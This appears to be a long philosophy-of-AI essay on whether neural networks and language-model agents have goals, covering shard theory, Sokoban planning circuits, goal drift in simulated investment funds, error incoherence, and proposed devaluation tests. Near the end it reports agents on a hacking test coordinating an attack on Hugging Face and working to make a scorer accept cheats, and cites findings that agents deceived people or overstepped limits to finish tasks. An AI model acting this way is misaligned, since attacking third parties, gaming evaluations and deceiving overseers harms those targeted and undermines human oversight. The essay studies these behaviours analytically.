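Alex Turner, who supervised the maze study, had already proposed a theory with Quintin Pope that fits such a network well. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, human values are influences on decisions, which Pope and Turner call shards. Rewards build up these shards, and particular situations activate them. For example, a friend's smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. This creates a "friendship shard" that affects later decisions when friends are involved.

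*Shard theory*, described in an entry on LessWrong, a website where many AI safety researchers write, extends the idea to neural networks. It holds that circuits that lead to reward grow stronger and become more likely to act in similar situations. In a large network, some of these circuits, or shards, might be sophisticated enough to model as negotiating with each other, which could explain why people sometimes act against their better judgement. Pope and Turner also compare shards to bidders, with a shard for juice bidding for plans that end in juice. This resembles the idea that the basal ganglia choose among competing requests, except that shards can bid for whole plans as well as movements.

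The maze network's two destinations don't by themselves rule out a single objective. A shopper who cares about both price and quality has one objective with two terms, and it will lead her to choose the cheaper coat in one shop and the better one in another. Likewise, the network could have a single objective that weighs the value of the cheese against the length of the path.

However, Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even when they took the number of steps into account. An objective that trades off the value of cheese against the effort of reaching it explains this badly, because only the steps should matter. Cheese just behind a long wall should attract the network no more than cheese the same number of steps away across the maze. It looks more as if nearby cheese triggers an attraction, as shard theory would predict.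 They also made two vectors, patterns of activity to add or subtract, one for the cheese and one for the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector weakened the pull of the cheese, adding the corner vector strengthened the pull of the corner, and doing both produced both effects. But adding the cheese vector didn't strengthen the pull of the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector didn't weaken the pull of the corner.

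Separate influences can still combine to produce orderly behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again to find another. They then put each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and included objects with a colour or shape that no agent had met in training.

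Nothing in the training rewarded consistent preferences between these objects. To see whether the agents had them anyway, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the cross scores 2, the ring 1 and the plus sign 0, the agent should choose the cross over the ring 73 per cent of the time, the ring over the plus sign 73 per cent, and the cross over the plus sign 88 per cent. No scores could fit an agent that preferred the cross to the ring, the ring to the plus sign, and the plus sign to the cross. The scores correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs that Brown and Young had left out when calculating them.

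So each agent behaved roughly as if it had a single ranking, but that ranking had formed piece by piece. The agents valued features of objects, generally shape more than colour. Features from the first stage of training kept some of their value even if the second stage never rewarded them. If the two goals shared a feature, its value grew, and the new feature in the second goal gained much less than it otherwise would have, so reversing the order of training could produce quite different preferences. This supports shard theory's account of how values form, but gives much less support to its claim that they stay separate.

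Brown and Young's test might not detect attractions that depend on the situation, because they averaged over 100 mazes for each pair. For example, an agent that always went to the nearer object would appear to prefer neither. The 2023 network could therefore have had a consistent average preference for cheese over the corner and still have switched between them from maze to maze.

### A plan for pushing boxes

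Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of model-free network that became very good at Sokoban. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such a network plans. To count as planning, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The researchers used 160-weight probes of the kind described above. For each square, one probe predicted which way the next box there would go, if any, and another predicted the side from which the player would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes trained on the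 board itself. When the researchers drew each prediction as an arrow on its square, the arrows usually formed routes from the boxes to the targets.

The arrows also changed before the player moved. In some examples they first traced an obvious route that was blocked and then a longer one that worked. These examples were selected, so the evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker than the probe evidence that it has them. In a more systematic test, Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 games, which gave the network fifteen extra passes through its layers. Over those passes, the decoded plans became more accurate predictions of what the player later did. During training, the more accurately the probes could read the network's plans, the more additional puzzles it solved when given extra time before moving.

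To test whether the plans had any effect, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 more in which a box could. Left alone, the network takes the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with patterns from untrained probes:

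| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | With untrained patterns | Box takes the long route | With untrained patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Meaningless disturbances sometimes made the player take the longer route, so the trained patterns need to be compared with them. The trained patterns were much more effective, especially in the third layer. They worked partly by changing the network's activity at squares the player had not yet reached, so the network was responding to information about future moves.

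### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design builds these plans. They found that 59 of its 96 channels hold parts of a route, and they call these path channels. A high value on one square of a "right" channel means that a box or the player will move right from that square. When the researchers kept erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate dropped by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

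The network changes these values with kernels, small blocks of weights that it applies identically at every square. Some kernels start a path beside each box and each target. Others extend the paths by copying activity to the next square, forward from the box and backward from the target. They usually extend a path straight ahead, and turn it mainly when the way ahead is blocked. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop paths from growing into them. When a path reaches a dead end, the same kernels carry the negative values back along it, which erases its last few steps and lets another path take over.

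If two paths lead a box off the same square in different directions, they inhibit each other until only one remains, like the deer's urges to feed and to flee when inhibition is strong. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one soon disappeared, but when they removed the weights connecting the two directions, both stayed active.

This process favours short routes without measuring them. Suppose one route from a box to a target is six squares long, another is ten, and each path grows from both ends by one square per pass. The short path is complete after three passes and the long one after five, so the short path has two passes to gain strength and suppress the long one. (The real kernels are less regular than this.) Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the network choose the longer of two paths. They also made the kernels that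 extend paths 1.4 times as strong, which let a network trained on boards ten squares wide solve one forty squares wide.

Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they describe their account as partial. But it improves on the earlier probes, which also gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. Changing the path channels altered the player's next move in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for the probes.

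### Planning without a planner

This is the clearest example so far of planning that consists of simple repeated processes. Each kernel combines the values on a few neighbouring squares, and applying the same kernels repeatedly produces a route, tests it against the walls and replaces it if it fails. No part of the network surveys the board and decides on a route. Toto's map found routes in a similar way, but Matarić designed that process, whereas this network learned its own through training.

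This explanation reduces the plan to simpler processes without eliminating it. Researchers can still read the plan in the path channels and change it, and the player then follows the new version. The plan can also be wrong. The network even holds a later step ready while carrying out an earlier one, which is one of the things Bratman expects of intentions. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, separate long-term channels store the second box's move until the first has gone.

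But the processes mostly differ from the feedback loops that control theorists have in mind. The network feeds its activity back into itself, but nearly all of this happens between moves, when nothing in the world has changed. Extending a path is closer to the imagined rehearsal that reductionists use to explain planning, since it doesn't reduce an error between a perception and a reference value. It also relies on a partial model of the game, because the kernels encode the fact that moving right pushes a box one square to the right. The case therefore supports the view that goals and plans consist of many simple processes, but it doesn't show that all of those processes work like thermostats.

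Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. AI safety researchers worry about such systems because the goal may differ from the one that training rewarded. Here the difference is harmless. The network lost 0.1 points per step during training, but the values in its path channels don't depend on the length of a route. The network works out how to get boxes onto targets in Sokoban, but it can't weigh that goal against any other and, unlike the woman who is going to Lisbon, never had to choose it.

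### Language models on a grid

Language models learn from a very wide range of text before anyone uses them as agents, so they have many more chances to pick up competing goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes tests on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model received each grid as text, with one symbol per square, and moved one step at a time toward a goal square. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the goal guided the model more than any habit of moving in a particular direction.

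The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. Removing the door made the key useless. Although the model could see the whole grid, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* suggests that the task in the prompt was competing with associations from training, since keys usually lead to progress in games.

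This is what one would expect from shard theory, but the effect is small. About 97 per cent of the model's moves were optimal even with the useless key present, so the 75 per cent refers to a small number of mistakes. In another test, a key lay on one of two equally short routes, and the model collected it in 67 per cent of runs. Collecting it added no distance, so the result could reflect a weak preference that only breaks ties.

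Probes recovered an approximate map of the grid from the model's activity. On average, they placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions, but they were poor at locating walls. More than half of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the decoded map, so some apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may be errors about where things are. Overall, however, the true grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, so the probes must have missed some of the information the model was using.

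Other probes were used to predict the model's next ten moves. They got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before the reasoning, they got the first five moves all right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guesses. This does not establish that the model had a plan, because a probe that detected only the direction of the goal would also easily beat random guessing, since a walk to the top right consists mostly of moves up and to the right. Changing the activity in one layer at a time did not alter the model's behaviour, and only changing all the layers at once had an effect. The information may be spread through the model, or the probes may have been detecting information the model doesn't use.

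### Knowing the better move

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar gap in three language models. The models had to cross small grids, seeing only the adjacent squares, and shop on a simulated website. They often went back and forth between the same two squares. Yet a probe could usually identify the best move from their activity. In the grids, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34 to 58 per cent of the situations tested, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2 per cent.

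Pushing the activity along the direction the probe had learned had little effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues had more success with a different pattern, which they found by measuring how activity changes when one option becomes better than another. They used the probe to choose a move and this pattern to steer the model towards it. The smallest model then reached the goal in 30 per cent of grids instead of 14, and the other two improved by 6 and 9 percentage points.

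The probe's results may not show that the models knew the better move and failed to make it, because the researchers trained the probe on the correct answers. The models' activity also contained a very accurate map of the squares seen so far, and the probe may have learned to choose a move from that map, a step the models themselves had not taken. The success of the second pattern counts only partly against this explanation, since good advice from outside would also improve a poor navigator. If Luo and colleagues are right, though, a system can compare its options without acting on the comparison, and a planning subject must do both.

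There is better evidence that some language models plan over very short distances. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if a representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words before it. They gave models from the Qwen-3 family phrases such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" over the more common "a". The smallest models always chose "a". A model with 14 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, usually chose "an" correctly, and its activity included a component for "accountant" before it wrote "an". Switching such components off made "an" less likely. Strengthening them in middle-sized models that had failed made those models more likely to choose "an".

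Choosing an article is simple, but it has the basic structure of means and ends, because the model picks an earlier word to suit a later one. Longer plans were rare in these models. When they completed couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance but did not shape the line to lead up to it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did shape the line. They gave it a line that ended in "grab it", and its reply ended in "rabbit". When they changed a component for "rabbit" inside the model, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

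### One objective or many influences

People who ask whether a network has one objective or many loops may be asking about its operations or about its ends. The Sokoban network has many operations, but they all serve the end of getting boxes onto targets. The maze network has two ends that can conflict. Finding simple local operations, however many, therefore doesn't show that a network lacks a single objective. These experiments would be more informative:

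| Experiment | Result that would indicate one objective | Result that would indicate many influences |
|---|---|---|
| Change the internal state for one target | Routes and trade-offs change together in every setting | Behaviour changes only in settings that normally trigger that influence |
| Offer the same choices in many different settings | One fixed set of values, with costs such as distance, predicts the choices | Preferences reverse in ways that no fixed set of values predicts |
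| Disable one part that leads toward a target | Other parts find another way to the same target | That behaviour disappears and the rest carries on unchanged |

A network could have a single objective for some tasks and loose reactions for others. The experiments also need to be combined, because each result has another possible explanation. Consistent choices could come from several influences that happen to balance, which Brown and Young's averages might hide. One part may take over from another only because the network contains spare copies of the same reaction.

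Researchers can run a version of outcome devaluation on language models because they can change an agent's task with a sentence. Suppose an agent is halfway to a goal square, with a useless key nearby, when a researcher tells it that the square no longer counts and that it should go to the opposite corner. If one objective directs the agent, the route that probes decode from its internal activity should change before it next moves, and copying the changed activity into another run should send that agent to the opposite corner too. Neither agent should head for the key. If the decoded route changes but the agent still drifts toward the key, at least one influence on its behaviour doesn't depend on the objective it was given.

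## Attributing goals to artificial agents

Many current AI agents consist of a language model, some tools and a short program that connects them. The program sends the model a written task and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model generates text, which may include an instruction to use a tool, such as a search engine or a trading account. The program carries out the instruction, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back. This continues until the model generates a message that the task is finished or somebody stops the program.

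Suppose such an agent manages an investment fund, and its task is to maximise the fund's profit. It sees the results of its trades and adjusts, so it is part of a feedback loop. But people who hold the five views would look for its goal in different places.

A control theorist would look for something the agent holds steady. "Maximise profit" does not specify a reference value, so she would need a more definite variable, such as the proportion of the fund invested in the most profitable companies. If a researcher secretly sold those shares and the agent bought them back, the agent would pass Powers's test. Its reference value would come from the task text and whatever in the network turns that text into trades.

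The agent's task text names a goal, and anyone who edits it can redirect the agent. Brooks wanted to do without this kind of explicit representation, though he might point out that the agent rereads the text at every step, much as his robots kept looking at the world.

Interpretationists attribute goals to an agent based more on the pattern in its behaviour than on the text of its task. On this view, an agent that keeps buying shares in low-emission companies at a loss wants low emissions, even though its task is to make a profit.

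On the organisational approach, the agent has no goal of its own. If the fund loses everything, its investors are poorer, but nothing in the agent deteriorates. Its task also comes from outside, so it does not meet Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency. It would be harder to deny that the agent had its own goal if it earned the money for its electricity and computers and shut down when it ran out. Even then, its stored weights would last without its help, like the copper pipe in the heating system.

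A planning theorist would ask whether the agent commits itself to anything. The agent might write "sell the oil shares next quarter" in its record, turn down a deal that depends on keeping them, and then sell them. The note would then do much of what Bratman expects of an intention, even though it is outside the network. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that give words literal meaning. Their claim is about what a speaker needs to mean something, and an agent might lack those intentions but still keep to a plan.

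### What makes an artificial system an agent

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that whether an artificial system is an agent depends on how it was trained. He counts systems trained by reinforcement learning as agents, but not systems trained by supervised learning, which learn to reproduce the right answers from examples. For example, one network might learn chess by copying a grandmaster's moves, and another by playing games and receiving a reward for each win. Both may learn to give up a pawn in the same position, the first because the grandmaster did and the second because doing so has led to wins.

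Language models are hard to classify by Butlin's criterion. Developers first train them to predict the next word of existing text, a form of supervised learning, and then often use reinforcement learning. By this criterion, a model could become an agent partway through its training without any change to its design. The criterion helps explain why a network acts as if some results were valuable, but it is less useful for predicting what the network will do, because two networks with identical weights will behave alike whatever their training histories.

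Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks that no single property is enough, and proposes five dimensions. The fund manager does well on some and badly on others:

| Dimension | What it involves | The fund manager |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Ascribing goals helps predict the system. At a higher level, it works out which action leads to the most valuable result. | Meets the lower standard. The higher one needs testing. |
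| Autonomy | Starting to act without being told to, and learning rather than relying on built-in knowledge | Mixed. It learned most of what it knows, but waits for a task. |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without human help | High, if nobody has to approve its trades |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on each other over a long time | Fairly high |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that the system can reflect on | Unclear. It can write down reasons and revise them, but they may not be what moves it. |

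This helps explain why people disagree about whether language models are agents. Without tools, a model only produces text, so Dung rates its efficacy as almost zero. Connecting it to a trading account increases its efficacy without changing the network.

Butlin has also argued that some reinforcement learners act for reasons, because they use a model of their surroundings to choose actions and so respond to facts that count in favour of those actions. Dung replies that this amounts only to the higher level of goal-directedness. He thinks acting for a reason requires beliefs and probably the ability to consider a reason and accept or reject it, but he doesn't require consciousness. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead proposes a single criterion, the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. The fund manager seems to meet this criterion when it compares two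 trades before making one, but *E. coli* does not.

### What a chatbot wants

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply interpretationism to chatbots, as *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains. The same network may run in millions of conversations, arguing for a policy in one and against it in another. No simple set of desires predicts all of this, so Goldstein and Lederman don't attribute desires to the network as a whole. They look for the largest unit within the system whose behaviour a simple and coherent set of desires does predict. A single conversation is a good candidate. If they are right, there is no general answer to what ChatGPT wants, just as there is none to what English speakers want.

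The philosopher David Chalmers holds a similar view. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes "quasi-agents", each tied to the memory of one conversation, that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He thinks the user is still talking to the same individual if the service switches to another model halfway through the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think there would be two individuals, because they put more weight on what happens inside the network. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has objected that there is no lasting individual at all, since little more than the transcript connects one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also reuses its internal processing of earlier words. In one fairly small model, Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st word or word-fragment draws on 64,000 connections to this earlier processing.

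Cook, Modig and colleagues write in *What Do LLMs Want?* that language models "don’t actually want anything: they aren’t sentient". An interpretationist would reject this inference because interpretationism doesn't require sentience, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. But Cook and colleagues also look for hidden preferences in what models do, so the disagreement is largely about the word "want".

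An experiment in *Do LLMs Have Desires?* gives a better reason for doubt. When language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved, they report preferring some to others. The experimenters gave models a chance to bring about the outcomes they had said they preferred by producing better work. The models didn't improve their work, although they did when the prompt urged them to try harder. So they could have done better, but the outcomes didn't motivate them. They may not have believed that their work would save anyone. Even so, their stated preferences predicted what they would say much better than how hard they would try, and an interpretationist has to consider both.

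### Reading goals from the inside

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more direct way to identify a system's goals. He wants researchers to build a "thought logger", a program that examines an AI system's internal workings and records the system's beliefs and goals over time. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, then a judgement that a certain queen move has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and then the goal of making that move.

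Such a log would have to identify the agent's attitudes as well as the concepts active inside it. If the concept of emissions is active inside the fund manager, the agent may be trying to reduce emissions, or it may merely believe that some investors want to reduce them. Chalmers also distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a network holds in its activity, from lasting ones, which it holds in its weights. The fund manager could therefore have two goals at once, one that the task text has activated and another that training has left in the weights but nothing has yet triggered.

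Existing methods are far from producing such a log. Most probes test for one statement at a time, so they won't find a goal that nobody thought to test for. Nearly all of this research is about beliefs, and even those seem to affect only some of a model's answers. Researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it. But when they gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A goal that researchers find or insert might be just as limited.

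*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that internal evidence isn't enough without behavioural evidence. A researcher might call an internal state a desire because it plays the role desires play in ordinary psychology, but it may play that role only under the conditions of her experiment. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) accepts that an agent's trustworthiness seems to depend on its beliefs and desires, but questions whether Chalmers's proposal works for agents. Chalmers can accept that behaviour matters, since he thinks that what a state represents depends on both what causes it and how the system uses it.

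### Whether the goal lasts

An agent's goal is useful for prediction only if it lasts. Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions "goal drift". Arike and colleagues introduced a way to measure it in *Technical Report* (2025), using a simulated investment fund. All the agents they tested drifted to some degree, and as the record grew longer, they became more likely to copy patterns in it.

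Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, running each experiment ten times. The task was to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged the agent to cut emissions, and no investment did both. Let *S* be the money in investments that suit the assigned goal, *M* the money in those that suit the other goal, and *T* the total budget. The drift score is:

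drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

If an agent has 80 million dollars in profitable companies and 20 million in low-emission ones, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.2. When an agent invests the whole budget, the score is the fraction in the wrong investments.

The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal over 30 rounds, but the newer models' drift scores were almost exactly zero. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, although neither had drifted when it started from the beginning. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal.

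A written record was therefore enough to pass a goal from one network to another, without transferring any of the first network's internal activity. This fits Chalmers's idea that an individual can survive a change of model. But two of the models recovered despite receiving the same record, so the goal depends on the network as well as the text.

In another experiment, the agents had to cut emissions for the first 32 rounds and then switch to profit. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten rounds after the switch, most could tell that profit was now the goal. They put new money into profitable companies but failed to sell the low-emission shares the fund already held. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten rounds. An observer who saw only the fund's holdings might conclude that the other models were pursuing both profit and low emissions, when they were pursuing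 profit badly.

How well models followed instructions didn't explain which models drifted. When the task was to make a profit and the user later asked for low emissions, Qwen3-235B kept to the task more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, yet it drifted easily in other tests. Results from a simulated emergency department, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of sicker ones, also suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the situation. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results are better evidence of what can cause drift than of how much today's agents drift.

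### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that fails at its task may be pursuing a different goal, or it may not be pursuing any goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by giving a model the same task many times. They divide its average error into bias, which measures how far its typical result is from the target, and variance, which measures how much its results differ from each other:

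error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Suppose that four agents should each keep 50 per cent of a fund in bonds, and that each does the task four times:

| Percentage in bonds | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 30, 50, 30, 50 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 30, 70, 30, 70 | 0 | 400 | 1 |
| 49, 51, 49, 51 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent that always chooses 30 per cent behaves as if it had a different target. The agent that alternates between 30 and 70 per cent is just as far off each time, but no single target explains its errors. The last agent also scores 1, although it does the task almost perfectly, because the score measures the kind of errors an agent makes, not their size.

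Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on software repairs and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and adapted the formula to each type of task. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were.

Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could have produced this result. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the answers to each science question into those with more reasoning than usual for that question and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer answers were clearly more incoherent. They found the same for software repairs. However, when they told models to reason for longer, incoherence usually fell slightly. So more reasoning doesn't always make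 a model erratic. A model may reason for an unusually long time because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

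Averaging several answers also reduces incoherence. For the agent that alternates between 30 and 50 per cent, averaging four independent attempts would cut the variance from 100 to 25 and leave the bias unchanged, so its incoherence would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. With o4-mini, variance fell at about this rate. But an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as selling a company's shares.

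The results of Hägele and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Inconsistent answers may show the limits of a model's ability rather than a lack of goals. A student who guesses at the hardest questions in an exam will give different answers each time she takes it, even though she always wants to pass. The tasks also had clear correct answers, and the researchers believe that training had rewarded roughly the right things. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve.

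### Twelve hundred agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking skills began exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and reasoning. They concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), under the same title, reports that the agents had a cheat for the whole test within four hours but then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats, which is hard to explain if their only goal was to get the answers.

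This inference is reasonable, but the agents' own words are unreliable evidence. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The agents in this incident pursued an unintended goal for days, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the "hot mess" results that agents can't pursue one for long.

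The motive may have belonged to each agent separately or to the group. Seven hundred agents with similar training, taking the same test, could each develop the same motive without working together. These agents did coordinate. To find out whether the group also had a goal, researchers could rerun the situation in a sealed simulation and remove the agents working on one part of the problem. If others noticed the gap and took over, as young honeybees replace missing foragers, the group would have a goal in the same sense that the colony does. Unlike the colony, the group might also have a represented goal, because the agents could write it on their message board.

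Beckmann and Butlin discuss a third possibility. A language model can adopt different personas, and they take seriously the view that every conversation in which a network adopts the same persona belongs to a single mind. If the agents shared a network and a persona, the motive might then belong to one individual that joined the attack in about 700 of its branches and stayed out of it in about 500. Beckmann and Butlin allow that branches can have conflicting beliefs because they have had different experiences, and a defender of this view could say the same about conflicting actions. But the view then predicts little about what any one branch will do.

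### A devaluation test for an agent

Outcome devaluation could show whether an agent works for a result or just continues what it has been doing. Suppose an agent organising a conference must make sure that all the delegates can follow the talks and have somewhere to stay. It has spent 40 steps using one tool to order French translations of the talks and another to book hotel rooms.

An email then arrives. In half of the runs, it says that the French-speaking delegates have cancelled, so the translations are worthless. In the other half, it says that local families will put everyone up for free, so the hotel rooms are worthless. For the next 20 steps, both tools reply only "request received", so the agent can't learn from new results that its work is useless. As in the experiments with rats, each half serves as a control for the other:

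| What drives the agent | When translations are worthless | When hotel rooms are worthless |
|---|---|---|
| The value of each result | Stops translating, keeps booking | Keeps translating, stops booking |
| The pattern of its earlier steps | Keeps doing both | Keeps doing both |
| A general reaction to changed plans | Does less of both | Does less of both |

The task has to state the purpose and leave the means to the agent. If it had told the agent to translate the talks into French, an agent that carried on might just be following instructions.

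If the agent keeps translating, the researcher can investigate why in ways that are impossible with a rat. She can copy the run and ask the copy who is coming to the conference, to check whether the agent has taken in the email while leaving the original run undisturbed. In a second copy, she can replace the record of earlier translations with a one-line summary. If that copy stops translating, the record was sustaining the behaviour, much as practice sustains a habit. If it continues, the cause is more likely to be a disposition from training.

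An agent that stops translating has shown that it responds to the value of the translations, but it may value them only as a means to something else, such as a good rating from the organiser. The researcher could test this by telling the agent that nobody will see or rate the rest of its work. If it then neglects the delegates, the rating was the goal. However, the agent may not believe her. Illness makes a rat find the food disgusting, but the agent must rely on a sentence in an email, which may be part of a test, as current models sometimes suspect.

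The closest existing experiment is another by Menon and colleagues. An agent pursued profit for 15 rounds, then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to call for low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting usually switched. The two that kept pursuing profit resemble the extensively trained rats, since their past behaviour outweighed the new goal. But the experiment replaced the instruction rather than making profit worthless, so it can't show whether the models that switched cared about either result or were following whatever instruction they had.

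### Prediction, responsibility and interests

The source of a goal matters most for prediction. If the goal comes from the task text, editing the text should change it. If it comes from the record, a fresh start should remove it. If it comes from training, it is likely to turn up again in other tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

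METR's findings suggest that most misbehaviour so far has served the task at hand. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish, them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. So assuming that agents aim to finish their task currently predicts their behaviour better than assuming that they aim to gain power. But an agent with a long-term goal might behave in the same way until it had an opportunity to pursue that goal.

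The source of a goal also affects who is responsible for what an agent does. If the fund manager breaks the law because its task instructions required it, the person who wrote them seems most at fault. If it does so because training rewarded profit regardless of how it was made, the developer seems most at fault. Whether the agent itself could ever be responsible is a separate question. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada considers an agent responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for it. An agent can be punished only if it lasts long enough, and the fund manager may exist only until its conversation ends. Dung's requirement that an agent can reflect on its reasons also matters here, because there is little point in blaming something that can't consider whether it should have acted differently.

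The step from goals to interests is the least secure. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires according to almost all of the theories it considers. Someone who thinks a life goes well when desires are satisfied could conclude that such agents have interests. But if those desires change whenever the record does, it is hard to say what would benefit the agent. Beckmann and Butlin describe a related argument by the philosopher Christopher Register that an entity's desires or values must be coherent to some degree before anything can benefit or harm it.

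Many people think that interests also require feelings. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin says that the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad is arguably sufficient for moral status and may be necessary for it. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports results that might seem to indicate such feelings. Researchers rewarded and punished language models in a maze and found an internal pattern that tracked how well a model was doing relative to its goals. When they strengthened the pattern linked to punishment, the models described themselves in negative terms, even in tasks unrelated to the maze.

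This is good evidence that the models keep some estimate of their own success, which is more than a thermostat needs to control a room's temperature. But a chess program also estimates whether it is winning, and few people think that losing is bad for it. Someone who ties interests to self-maintenance would say that failing in the maze was not bad for the language models either, since it did not threaten their existence.
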